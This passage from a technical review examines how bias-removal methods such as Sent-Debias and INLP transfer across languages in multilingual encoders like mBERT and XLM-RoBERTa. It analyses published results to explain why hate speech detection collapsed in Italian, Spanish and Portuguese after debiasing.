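Removing gender information in one language hardly removed it in the others. Gonen and colleagues ran 100 rounds of INLP in one language, applied the projection to all three languages, and trained new gender classifiers on the projected representations. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

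| Biographies | Before | English INLP | French INLP | Spanish INLP | Always guessing "male" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 53.7 |
| French | 97.8 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 71.5 |
| Spanish | 85.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 | 72.6 |

INLP hid gender completely in the language it was trained on. In the other two languages, removing 100 of mBERT's 768 dimensions lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 points.

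A gender classifier trained on English can work on French even when erasing the English gender direction leaves gender detectable in French. As an invented example, suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first reflects gender in every language, the second only in English and the third only in French. English men are at (1, 1, 0) and English women at (−1, −1, 0), while French men are at (1, 0, 1) and French women at (−1, 0, −1). A classifier with the English weights (1, 1, 0) gives French men a score of 1 and French women −1, so it classifies them all correctly. Erasing the English direction moves French men to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and French women to (−0.5, 0.5, −1), which a new French classifier can still separate perfectly. The English classifier transfers because the two languages share one gender component, but erasure has to cover every component that reflects gender.

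mBERT has this kind of structure. Gonen and colleagues compared the 100 directions that INLP found in English with the 100 it found in French. The first directions in the two languages had a cosine of 0.777, the second 0.597 and the third 0.453. By the formula above, erasing the English direction would leave 63%, 80% and 89% of the length of its French counterpart. Across all pairs of directions, the average absolute cosine was 0.037, barely more than the 0.029 expected for random directions in 768 dimensions. The shared directions were also the ones that predicted gender best.

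Sent-Debias usually removes a single direction. If that direction is close to the dominant one, it is the part of gender most likely to be shared across languages, so subtracting it should have some effect in other languages. But these cosines are only a rough guide, because INLP takes its directions from the weights of classifiers trained on labelled biographies, while Sent-Debias finds its direction by running PCA on sentences with swapped words.

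### Nouns for objects have a gender too

English marks gender mainly in pronouns and in words for people. In Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Polish, every noun has a grammatical gender, and the words that describe it must agree with it. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) gives the example of the Polish word *bocian* ("stork"). It is masculine, so the adjective "beautiful" takes its masculine form, *piękny*, whatever the bird's sex.

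A method that detects masculine and feminine wording will pick up grammatical gender along with the gender of people. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, estimated the two separately in Spanish and French word embeddings. For people's gender, they used PCA on pairs such as *mujer* ("woman") and *hombre* ("man"), much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did in English. For grammatical gender, they found the direction that best separated about 3,000 masculine nouns from about 3,000 feminine ones. This direction predicted a noun's grammatical gender with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

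The directions for grammatical gender and people's gender had a cosine of 0.389, so they overlap only partly. Unlike Sent-Debias, Zhou and colleagues' method subtracts the grammatical component from the direction for people's gender, which leaves 92% of its length. Spanish nouns such as "map" and "spoon" lay close to zero on the corrected direction.

*Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found that grammatical gender affected word embeddings more than stereotyped topics did. Replacing each word with its dictionary form weakened both effects.

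Grammatical gender also changes what counts as bias. In English, "nurse" should be neutral, so any lean towards "she" is suspect. Spanish has *enfermera* for a female nurse and *enfermero* for a male one, which should lean in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested whether they leaned equally far. Along their direction for people's gender, female occupation words lay further to the female side than male occupation words did to the male side. In a space shared with English, "nurse" was closer to *enfermera* than to *enfermero*, while "lawyer" was closer to the male *abogado* than to *abogada*. Subtracting the whole gender component, as Sent-Debias does, removes the legitimate difference between *enfermero* and *enfermera* along with the asymmetry.

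### Swapping one word breaks agreement

Sent-Debias makes its sentence pairs by replacing a gendered word with its counterpart. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, show what goes wrong with this Spanish sentence:

*El ingeniero alemán es muy experto.* ("The German engineer is very skilled.")

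If the engineer is a woman, four of the six words change:

*La ingeniera alemana es muy experta.*

Replacing only *ingeniero* with *ingeniera* gives *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto*, which is ungrammatical. This copy differs from the original in the engineer's gender and in its broken agreement, and both affect the difference between the two sentences' embeddings.

A short calculation shows how the error can mislead PCA. Write g for the change in the embedding due to gender, male minus female, and e for the change due to the agreement error. If the original sentence is about a man, the female copy contains the error, and the male embedding minus the female one is g − e. If the original is about a woman, the male copy contains the error, and the difference is g + e. With equal numbers of each and with pair averages subtracted, PCA works from the matrix

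¼(ggᵀ + eeᵀ)

If g and e are perpendicular, the first principal component is the longer of the two. So if broken agreement changes an encoder's output more than gender does, Sent-Debias would find a direction for grammatical errors, and subtracting it would not remove gender information. If most of the original sentences are about men, the first component mixes g and e.

This calculation doesn't show that mBERT reacts so strongly to agreement errors, but Zmigrod and colleagues show that such errors can affect a language model's probabilities as much as gender does. They trained models on three versions of Spanish Wikipedia text: the original, one with added copies that swapped only the noun, and one in which their method also corrected the surrounding words. The table gives the log probabilities of four phrases about a good engineer. Values closer to zero mean a more probable phrase.

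| Phrase | Original text | Noun swapped | Agreement corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El ingeniero bueno* | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| *La ingeniera buena* | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| *El ingeniera bueno* (wrong) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |
| *La ingeniero buena* (wrong) | −33.2 | −32.8 | −33.6 |

With the original text, the correct male phrase was 3.7 units more probable than the correct female one. This was similar to the average gap between correct and wrong phrases, which was 3.25. After training on noun swaps, the ungrammatical *el ingeniera bueno* became the most probable of the four phrases, and the gap between the correct phrases was still 3.8. (The paper's summary of this example gives 6.2, which doesn't match the probabilities it lists.) Correcting the agreement reduced the gap to 2.0.

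Their method parses the sentence, changes the noun, infers which other words must change, and generates the new forms. It produced the right form for about 90% of the other words in Spanish test sentences. It still makes errors on phrases such as *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and writer"), because nothing in the grammar shows that both nouns refer to the same man.

Russian has a similar problem with verbs. "He spoke" is *он говорил* and "she spoke" is *она говорила*, so changing the pronoun alone leaves the wrong verb ending.

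### Sent-Debias on mBERT in four languages

Despite these obstacles, *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2023) reports that Sent-Debias works across languages. The researchers applied it and four other methods, including INLP and DensRay, to mBERT in English, French, German and Dutch. They estimated a direction in each language from 2.5% of its Wikipedia text, subtracted it from the last hidden state, and measured the effect in all four languages.

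Native speakers helped extend the translated word lists. This is hard in French, for example, because *fille* means both "girl" and "daughter" and is the counterpart of *garçon* ("boy"), *fils* ("son") and *gars* ("guy"). When a program swaps *fille* for a male word, the list doesn't determine which of the three is correct.

Their bias measure was CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 English sentence pairs about stereotypes of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words and differ in those that identify the group. For each sentence, the test masks the shared words one at a time and adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to them:

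score = Σⱼ log P(uⱼ | all other words in the sentence)

The ideal is again for the stereotypical sentence to score higher in 50% of pairs.

Reusens and colleagues used an existing translation for French and translated samples themselves for German and Dutch. They drew three random samples of 40 pairs. Judging by the reported percentages, gender, race and religion had 40 pairs each. The table shows the average distance from 50 over these three attributes, so lower is better.

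| Tested in | Before | English direction | French direction | German direction | Dutch direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.11 | 7.78 | 6.94 | 6.94 | 6.94 |
| French | 11.11 | 10.00 | 12.22 | 7.50 | 10.28 |
| German | 9.33 | 6.57 | 6.29 | 4.89 | 6.83 |
| Dutch | 17.66 | 15.14 | 14.86 | 14.59 | 15.71 |

Averaged over all 16 combinations, the distance fell from 11.05 to 9.59. This is the reported 13% reduction, the largest among the five methods. The drop is about 1.5 points, while a single pair in a sample of 40 accounts for 2.5 points. The 16 results are also not independent, because they reuse the same sentences.

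English got slightly worse with every direction, but this result depends on how the three samples are averaged. The table seems to calculate each sample's distance from 50 and then average the distances. If one averages the scores first, the English direction leaves the English gender score at 49.17 and brings race and religion each about one point closer to 50.

The gender scores give the best evidence of transfer. The English direction lowered the German gender score from 60.90 to 51.71 and the Dutch one from 56.32 to 49.59. For German, this was almost as good as using the German direction, which lowered the score to 50.00. Race and religion scores barely changed in most cases. For example, the religion score went from 71.67 to 72.50 in French and from 80.83 to 79.17 in Dutch.

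Some gender scores fell below 50, the unbiased score. The Dutch direction lowered the Dutch score from 56.32 to 47.05, and the French direction lowered the French score from 50.83 to 46.67, so French did worse with its own direction than with any other. Reusens and colleagues suggest that grammatical gender in French and German affected the results. They also note that the answer counted as preferable in their test was sometimes the generic masculine, a male form used for everyone.

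Reusens and colleagues claim "no performance disadvantages" outside English in their abstract, but by performance they mean the bias score. They did not train a classifier on the debiased embeddings, and they list downstream tasks as future work. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the collapse of hate speech detection in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

It is also compatible with INLP's failure to transfer. CrowS-Pairs uses the prediction layer that mBERT learned in pretraining, which stays fixed when the embeddings change. With a cosine of 0.777, the gender gap measured by fixed weights along the second language's direction would fall to 40% of its original size. Gonen and colleagues trained a new classifier after the projection, and it could use whatever gender information remained. A hate speech classifier trained on debiased embeddings could do the same.

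### Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian

Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, applied an English bias direction to more distant languages. They used XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual encoder, and 1,042 CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs on gender, race, nationality and religion, which they translated with Google Translate. They estimated a direction for each attribute from English Wikipedia text, subtracting each example's average before PCA. This appears to be the pair centring that keeps the gender difference in the data.

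The study compared Sent-Debias with two methods that retrain the encoder. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training sentences with the group words swapped. Dropout randomly switches off more of the network than usual during training. All three methods used only English text.

| Language | Bias score before | Reduction, augmentation | Reduction, dropout | Reduction, Sent-Debias |
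|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.06 | 12.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Chinese | 50.79 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| Russian | 38.30 | 6.3% | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Thai | 63.41 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 34.3% |
| Indonesian | 50.40 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.9% |

The reductions are much larger than those in mBERT, but the score measures something different. Zhou and Lu take the absolute difference between the log probability scores of the two sentences in each pair, average it over the pairs, and divide by the typical size of the scores. This score ignores which sentence is more stereotypical. A model with large differences that favor the stereotypical sentence in half the pairs would therefore score badly here but get a perfect 50 on the original CrowS-Pairs measure.

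A model can also lower this score by becoming less sensitive to the words that change. Qwen 2.5, which does not properly support Thai, scored 12.96 in Thai and 26.40 in Chinese, and Zhou and Lu attribute the low Thai score to poor comprehension rather than fairness. They did not test the debiased encoder on any task, so a lower score after Sent-Debias could also reflect poorer comprehension.

They suggest that the languages share a bias subspace. That would explain why an English direction has some effect in other languages, but not why the reduction was larger in Chinese and Thai than in English. If the benefit came only from overlap with the English direction, English should normally gain the most. One possible explanation is that the projection makes the encoder less sensitive to changed words in general, more so in some languages than in others.

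### Indian languages

Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, are more pessimistic about transfer from English. They tested counterfactual data augmentation and a prompt-based method called Self-Debiasing, but not Sent-Debias, on encoders for Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi.

Their test uses templates such as "___ likes to ___". It fills the first gap with a male or female Indian name and checks whether the model's predictions for the second gap depend on gender. The score is the share of predictions with a gendered association, from 0 to 1. Hindi verbs change with the gender of the subject, so some templates needed a male and a female version, which native speakers corrected.

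Swapping the words in English and then translating both sentences avoided the agreement problem, because it left the translation system to produce the right endings. The table shows scores after retraining on swapped sentences in different languages, with IndicBERT, an encoder for Indian languages, for comparison.

| Language of the swapped sentences | XLM-RoBERTa, English | XLM-RoBERTa, Indian languages | IndicBERT, Indian languages |
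|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| English | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The tested language | – | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| The tested language and English | – | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

In XLM-RoBERTa, removing a direction learned from English sentences reduced the English bias score by 22% but the average for the Indian languages by only 4%. In IndicBERT, it did not reduce the Indian-language average. Pooling sentences from the six Indian languages worked best for both encoders. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that languages with similar structure and culture help each other. The size of the pooled set may also have contributed, since it is larger than the set for any one language. Self-Debiasing raised the average bias score in both encoders.

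These results agree with Zhou and Lu's more closely than the two papers' conclusions do. In both studies, augmentation with English text worked several times better in English than in other languages. Zhou and Lu found strong transfer only with Sent-Debias, which Vashishtha and colleagues did not try. The conclusions may therefore differ because of the methods tested rather than the languages.

### Do intrinsic scores predict bias in classification?

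All the favourable results above are intrinsic bias scores. They would still be useful for hate speech detection if a model with a better score also produced fairer classifiers.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this link on hundreds of models. They changed English and Spanish word embeddings to contain either less bias or more. For each version, they measured associations between word sets with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the word-level test on which SEAT is based, then trained a system on the embeddings and measured its bias. The tasks were hate speech detection in both languages and, in English only, working out which person a pronoun refers to.

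The pronoun task showed a moderate positive correlation for one type of embedding and none for the other. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with the gap in true positive rates was positive when the finished vectors were edited and negative when the training text was rebalanced. Spanish hate speech detection showed no overall positive correlation for bias concerning women or migrants. The groups in these experiments are the targets of the tweets, whereas those in the five-language corpus are the authors.

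Intrinsic bias was itself hard to measure in Spanish. An earlier translation of WEAT compared science words with art words, but nearly all the nouns in both lists were feminine, such as *ciencia* ("science") and *novela* ("novel"). Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of these nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica*.

One objection to their conclusion is that the intrinsic and task measures used different words and may have captured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the task data. With this closer match, the correlation became moderate to high for the pronoun task but remained weak or absent for hate speech detection.

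The choice of data also matters in newer models. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with task bias when calculated on the task's own dataset, but not when calculated on a different one (r² = 0.025). *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models on the job biographies. Some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with bias in predicting occupations, but CrowS-Pairs, the basis for both multilingual tests of Sent-Debias, correlated less strongly. Five models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

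In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested Sent-Debias in English. On the large version of BERT, one intrinsic score, based on how strongly the model links gendered words with occupations and other stereotyped words, fell from 1.301 to 0.514. The SEAT effect size stayed at 1.675.

They also trained a classifier to tell male from female words and applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". Sent-Debias made the gender signal much smaller, reducing the classifier's average confidence above chance from 0.20 to 0.02. But the signal was still almost as easy to recover, since the classifier assigned the stereotypical gender to 76% of the words after debiasing, compared with 78% before.

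They then fine-tuned BERT and ALBERT to predict occupations from biographies and to detect toxic online comments. For the comments, gender means the gender of the person discussed. The last column shows how much, on average, swapping the gendered words in a text changes the predicted probability.

| Encoder and task | TPR gap | Change after swapping gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, occupations | 0.135 → 0.132 | 0.051 → 0.007 |
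| ALBERT, occupations | 0.138 → 0.145 | 0.060 → 0.007 |
| BERT, toxic comments | 0.044 → 0.074 | 0.116 → 0.069 |
| ALBERT, toxic comments | 0.077 → 0.102 | 0.143 → 0.064 |

After Sent-Debias, the TPR gap, which is the difference between the two groups in how often the classifiers recognise true cases, hardly changed for occupations and grew for toxic comments. Much of this could be noise, since the error margins were 0.02 to 0.05. The effect of swapping words such as "he" and "she" fell sharply in every case, as expected, because Sent-Debias estimates its direction from such swaps.

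In English, ALBERT's accuracy on comments about women also fell with Sent-Debias, from 89.4% to 76.5%. The margin across ten training runs was 18 points, which suggests that the model failed badly in some runs and not in others. ALBERT was also unstable without Sent-Debias when Tokpo and colleagues deleted gendered words from the training comments, so the projection may not be the only cause of the instability.

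More recent work is divided. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its literature review that a change in an intrinsic score can leave a model's behaviour on tasks unchanged. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) report the opposite for a new method. They retrained three large language models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" The training penalises the squared difference between the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men", while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original.

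The retrained models had lower intrinsic bias and, in most settings, made fairer predictions about credit, employment and income, without a significant loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that reducing intrinsic bias can help with some tasks. But Arzaghi and colleagues retrained the models' weights directly for equal probabilities and tested the models on tables of personal data. Sent-Debias subtracts a fixed direction from the output without changing the weights, so their result gives little reason to expect that a better CrowS-Pairs score will lead to fairer hate speech detection.

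## What explains the loss of accuracy outside English?

Lin and colleagues attribute the low scores of Sent-Debias to under-fitting, which describes the failure but doesn't explain it. They didn't test why the method left hate speech detection intact in English but ruined it in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. The explanations in this section are therefore inferences, although the published scores rule some of them out. The scores best fit the explanation that the classifier never learned the task in those three languages, so it might have failed even without the projection.

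### How much one direction can take away

If someone trains a linear classifier after the projection, it loses only the information that the removed direction held and the other 767 dimensions don't. A simple model shows how little this usually is. Suppose the embeddings of hateful and harmless tweets form two round, bell-shaped clouds of equal spread, with their centres D standard deviations apart. The best linear classifier then has

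AUC = Φ(D/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let c be the cosine between the removed direction and the line joining the two centres. The projection shortens the distance to

D′ = D√(1 − c²)

The joint classifier, which Lin and colleagues trained on all five languages without debiasing, had an AUC of 0.80 in Spanish. Starting from there, the model predicts these values after a projection and retraining:

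| Cosine with the hate speech direction | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.03 (typical of a random direction) | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 |

Real embeddings don't form round clouds, but the result also holds for stretched clouds if one measures the cosine after rescaling the space to make them round. To lower the Spanish AUC to the reported 0.49, the removed direction would have to be almost identical to the one that separates hateful from harmless tweets.

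Experiments in English also suggest that removing one direction has little effect on accuracy. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from biographies with LEACE and retrained the occupation classifier, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Ravfogel and colleagues needed many rounds of INLP to hide an attribute deliberately, so information about hate speech should be hard to remove by accident.

Fine-tuning could weaken this protection. A two-class classifier's decision depends on a single direction, the difference between its two rows of weights, and fine-tuning may concentrate much of the hate speech signal along that direction. If PCA on the fine-tuned encoder happened to return it, the projection would remove most of what the encoder had learned about the task. However, Liang and colleagues estimated a new subspace after every fine-tuning and lost at most 3.6 points in English, and the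 English hate speech classifier lost no accuracy.

### Keeping the old classifier

The projection can do far more damage if the classifier's weights stay as they were. Let μ be the average embedding of a language and r the difference between one tweet's embedding and that average, so that h = μ + r. The projection then changes the tweet's score by

−⟨w, v⟩⟨μ, v⟩ − ⟨w, v⟩⟨r, v⟩

The first term is the same for every tweet in the language. If the classifier's weight along the removed direction is 2 and the language's average component there is 3, this term lowers every score by 6. Suppose the classifier flags everything above zero, and before the projection a hateful tweet scored 3 and a harmless one scored −1. If we ignore the second term, the scores become −3 and −7, and the classifier misses the hateful tweet. In a language whose average component is close to zero, the first term would barely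 change the scores.

Such a shift would explain why the number of flagged Spanish tweets fell from 378 to 18, but not why the Spanish AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.49. A shift that is equal for all tweets in a language doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't change the AUC. In the example, the hateful tweet still scores higher than the harmless one, and a cut-off of −5 would separate them again.

The low AUCs don't come from using yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. If they did, the reconstructed counts of flagged tweets would give AUCs of 0.497 in Spanish, 0.518 in Italian and 0.493 in Portuguese, but Lin and colleagues report lower values of 0.487, 0.497 and 0.386.

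The second term of the formula differs from tweet to tweet, so it can change the ranking or even reverse it. Suppose hateful tweets lie 3 units further than harmless ones along the removed direction but 1 unit less far along another. The classifier gives both directions a weight of 1. Before the projection, hateful tweets score 3 − 1 = 2 points higher on average. Afterwards, they score 1 point lower, and the AUC falls below 0.5. A classifier retrained on these tweets would give the other direction a negative weight and rank them correctly again.

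The Portuguese AUC of 0.386 could come from such a reversal, which would mean nobody retrained the classifier on projected Portuguese tweets. The same could be true of the 0.351 in the Polish row, which almost certainly comes from Portuguese tweets too.

Given the English results, Lin and colleagues probably did not simply apply a projection to their finished joint classifier. The percentages in this table were calculated from the printed accuracy and F-scores, in the same way as those for the test sets.

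| English classifier | Hateful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, no debiasing | 78% | 7.7% |
| Separate, no debiasing | 79% | 6.9% |
| Sent-Debias | 81% | 6.9% |

Sent-Debias flagged more of the hateful tweets and fewer of the harmless ones than the joint classifier did. A uniform shift in scores doesn't explain this, because it would move both percentages in the same direction. A new training run is a more plausible explanation than the projection improving the ranking of English tweets by accident. The result is also closer to that of the classifier trained only on English than to that of the joint one.

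### Projecting during training or only at test time

In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of using a projection with English BERT fine-tuned on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They applied the projection either only at test time or during both fine-tuning and testing.

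The bias test has over two million sentence pairs such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel". Neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, so an unbiased model should give the answer "neutral" a probability of 1. The table shows the average probability of that answer after removing either the direction from "he" to "she" or random directions.

| Projection | Gender direction | Random directions |
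|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | – |
| Test only | 0.396 | 0.398 |
| Fine-tuning and test | 0.516 | 0.338 |

Projecting only at test time made the bias score slightly worse, about as much as removing random directions did. Projecting throughout improved the score and barely changed accuracy on ordinary test sentences, which went from 90.22% to 90.23%.

Dev and colleagues call the effect of removing random directions negligible, but removing them throughout fine-tuning and testing lowered the score by 0.083, almost as much as removing the gender direction raised it. Fine-tuning with any projection therefore seems to change this measure considerably. Removing the gender direction still did much better than removing random ones, which supports projecting during fine-tuning as well.

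The experiment is weaker evidence about accuracy, because Dev and colleagues don't report how accurate BERT was when they projected only at test time. "Failed" here means that bias didn't fall. They also edited the vectors that enter BERT's first layer, which lets fine-tuning adapt all twelve layers to the change, whereas Sent-Debias edits the sentence embedding that comes out of the last layer.

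An experiment with the older encoder ELMo is closer to Sent-Debias because it removed a gender direction from the output of every layer. Accuracy on the development set fell only from 89.03% to 88.36%. The probability of "neutral" rose from 0.417 to 0.423, but removing random directions raised it to 0.428. Dev and colleagues suspect that removing random directions destroys some of the encoder's structure, so its predictions revert to "neutral". This reversion resembles the "false fairness" in hate speech detection.

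If Lin and colleagues applied the projection only at test time, their classifier could have suffered both the shift and the reversal described earlier. They don't specify when they applied it or whether they trained the classifier afterwards. Their paper links to the software libraries they used but not to their own code, so readers can't check these settings in the code.

### Was the classifier trained only on English?

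If the classifier was trained only on English, that would explain much of the loss, because it had no labelled tweets in the other languages to learn from. Sent-Debias was slightly more accurate in English than the separate English classifier, at 89.84% compared with 89.18%, but ranked tweets in the other languages no better than chance.

But the gap of 0.66 points between the two best English scores is weak evidence. If the English test set, like the others, contains 15% of the tweets, it has about 12,500 of them. Sampling error alone could then produce a gap that large between two equally good classifiers. Each score also comes from a single training run.

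Classifiers built on mBERT can transfer well between languages, as Gonen and colleagues' gender classifiers did. A classifier trained only on English should therefore have some ability to detect hate speech in Spanish, so an AUC of 0.49 is lower than expected.

Hate speech may transfer less well than gender because the collections in the corpus define it differently. The Spanish tweets come from a shared task on hate against immigrants and women, and the Polish ones from a task on cyberbullying. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sources may follow different annotation schemes. For example, an English classifier could learn to treat swearing as a sign of hate speech and then do badly in a collection where harmless tweets also contain a lot of swearing.

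A stronger objection is that the Polish row seems to hold a second, different set of predictions for the Portuguese tweets. One English classifier with one fixed projection would have produced the same predictions both times, so something must have differed between the two evaluations, such as the classifier, the bias direction or a random setting that stayed on during testing.

This would be easier to explain if a separate classifier had been trained in each language, because the Polish and Portuguese classifiers would then differ. The English result would still be close to that of the separate English classifier. However, we would need another reason why the Italian, Spanish and Portuguese training runs failed.

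Lin and colleagues may also have used a different encoder for the baseline. They state that their own framework uses mBERT, but they call the baseline "SENT-DEBIAS BERT", and Liang and colleagues built the original method on English BERT. An encoder pretrained only on English could do slightly better in English and much worse in other languages. The name is weak evidence, however, because Lin and colleagues also use "BERT" for their other mBERT baselines.

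### Where did the bias direction come from?

If Lin and colleagues estimated the direction from English sentences, as most available word lists require, it would miss part of the gender information in Spanish. That would leave some bias in place, but it would not reduce accuracy. Accuracy would fall only if the English direction also contained much of the signal for Spanish hate speech, or if the classifier was left unchanged while its Spanish inputs shifted substantially.

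Estimating the direction before fine-tuning would create a similar mismatch, because ten passes over the training data change the encoder. In a retrained classifier, this outdated direction is unlikely to coincide with the hate speech signal. If the projection was active throughout fine-tuning, the encoder could also have learned to encode useful information in other directions.

PCA may not have found gender. If the code subtracted class averages, as in the printed formula of Liang and colleagues, the first component would probably reflect topic or style. Some topics, such as immigration in the Spanish data, are closely related to hate speech, so removing a topic direction could reduce accuracy more than removing gender would. However, that one direction would still have to contain nearly all of the usable signal for its removal to bring the AUC down to chance.

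PCA could instead have found the difference between languages, but only if the sentences came from more than one language. In mBERT, much of the difference between a sentence and its translation is a constant shift, so language could easily be the largest source of variation in a mixed collection. The languages' averages would then be far apart along the removed direction, which is when the shifts for an unchanged classifier differ most between languages.

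Suppose the averages are −0.5 for English and 3 for Spanish. With a weight of 2, the projection raises English scores by 1 and lowers Spanish scores by 6. This could leave English classification almost intact and stop the classifier from flagging Spanish tweets. The shift wouldn't change the ranking within Spanish, so the AUC is again evidence against it being the whole explanation.

If PCA found topic or language in every run, that could also explain why Sent-Debias has the same accuracy for all four attributes, but a simpler explanation is that one classifier was scored four times.

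### Word pairs describe the wrong person

Pairs such as "he" and "she" mostly describe the people mentioned in a tweet, not its author. The words that best predict the author's gender are largely different. Huang and colleagues list the ten most predictive words for each gender in the English tweets. The female list includes "driving", "adorable" and "yoga", and the male list includes "players", "match" and "idiot". Of the twenty words, only "sir" and "bro" are gendered forms of address, and neither is in the ten pairs that Liang and colleagues used.

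This mismatch would explain why a bias score based on authors doesn't improve, such as the English gender gap, which barely changed, but it doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. If anything, removing the author's gender may be riskier, since "idiot" is a clue to both male authors and abusive language. The he–she direction could still matter in the Spanish data, where some of the hate is directed at women, but it would be only one of many clues to hate speech.

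Country and age don't have obvious word pairs. For nationality, Dev and colleagues took the first principal component of the vectors for eight words, such as "American", "Egyptian" and "Korean". With fixed word vectors, this direction had a cosine of only 0.56 with the direction from their full list, so it depended heavily on which nationalities they included. Removing the direction raised the probability of "neutral" from 0.713 to 0.808 with fixed word vectors but lowered it from 0.698 to 0.624 with ELMo.

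Nationality was not tried with BERT because BERT splits words such as "Kosovar" into several pieces, which makes a nationality direction in its input vectors hard to define. Sent-Debias avoids this by encoding whole sentences. But a sentence about an Egyptian need not come from Egypt, so the word list would still represent the person described rather than the writer.

*The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (Dev, 2020) used names from different centuries to detect age associations in word vectors. Swapping an old-fashioned name for a modern one would give Sent-Debias the pairs it requires for age. Again, these pairs would capture the apparent age of someone mentioned in a tweet, which may differ from the writer's age, as when a teenager writes about a grandmother.

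Pairs of words that mean the same thing but are used by different groups would be closer to what the corpus measures. For country, one could swap American "color" for British "colour", or Brazilian *ônibus* ("bus") for *autocarro*, the word used in Portugal. For age, one could pair expressions preferred by younger people with equivalents preferred by older people. The resulting direction would represent how the author writes, but most tweets contain none of these words, and authors also reveal their country by mentioning places, politicians and football clubs.

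A single list would be hard to use in all five languages because the groups differ. "Main country" means the United States in English, Italy in Italian and Brazil in Portuguese. The median author age is 43 in the Italian data and 26 in the Portuguese. If each language's data is split at its own median, a 35-year-old belongs to the younger group in Italian and the older group in Portuguese.

Estimating directions from the authors' labels would avoid the need for word lists, but some of the labels are wrong. In a check of 50 authors per language, crowd workers agreed with the inferred age group for 76% of the Spanish authors and with the inferred gender for 90%. If the crowd workers were right, the errors were random and the age groups were of equal size, the measured difference between the age groups' average embeddings would be 52% of its true length. Its direction would stay the same, apart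 from sampling noise, so imperfect labels could still be more useful than pairs that describe someone other than the author.

### Too little data, or a failed training run?

The Portuguese classifier had little training data, since 70% of the corpus is about 1,300 tweets, compared with 58,000 in English. If the published total is right, only about 268 hateful Portuguese tweets remain outside the test set, and some of those are in the development set. Even without debiasing, the joint classifier had an AUC of 0.60 in Portuguese, so there was little useful performance to lose through the projection.

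Scarce data can't explain the Spanish result as easily, since the separate classifier trained only on the Spanish tweets reached an AUC of 0.79. Even in Portuguese, a small convolutional network that Huang and colleagues trained on the tweets reached 0.72.

In the same study, the scores of the undebiased mBERT classifiers look very similar to those of Sent-Debias. The table lists the undebiased scores first, then the Sent-Debias scores.

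| Language | Accuracy, % | Macro-F, % | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 69.7 / 70.2 | 46.8 / 49.3 | 0.498 / 0.497 |
| Spanish | 60.5 / 60.2 | 50.2 / 39.4 | 0.505 / 0.487 |
| Portuguese | 61.3 / 59.0 | 52.5 / 40.7 | 0.524 / 0.386 |

In Italian, the two sets of scores are almost the same. In Spanish, accuracy and AUC are close, but macro-F is higher without debiasing. Huang and colleagues repeated hateful tweets in the training data until the classes were balanced, which probably made their classifier flag more tweets.

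The two studies also seem to have used the same test sets. The scores of all four Portuguese classifiers in the earlier study imply that about 39% of the test tweets were hateful, the same unusual share as in the results of Lin and colleagues. The imbalance therefore probably comes from the corpus's original split. It also means that the Portuguese training tweets contain much less hate speech, roughly 17%, and may differ from the test tweets in other ways. A classifier could learn a pattern from the training tweets that is reversed in the test tweets, which could also produce an AUC below 0.5.

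Huang and colleagues suggest that BERT did badly because it learned from Wikipedia articles, which differ from tweets in length, vocabulary and grammar. But Huang's later BERT classifiers were successful on the same corpus, so the training settings are a more likely cause.

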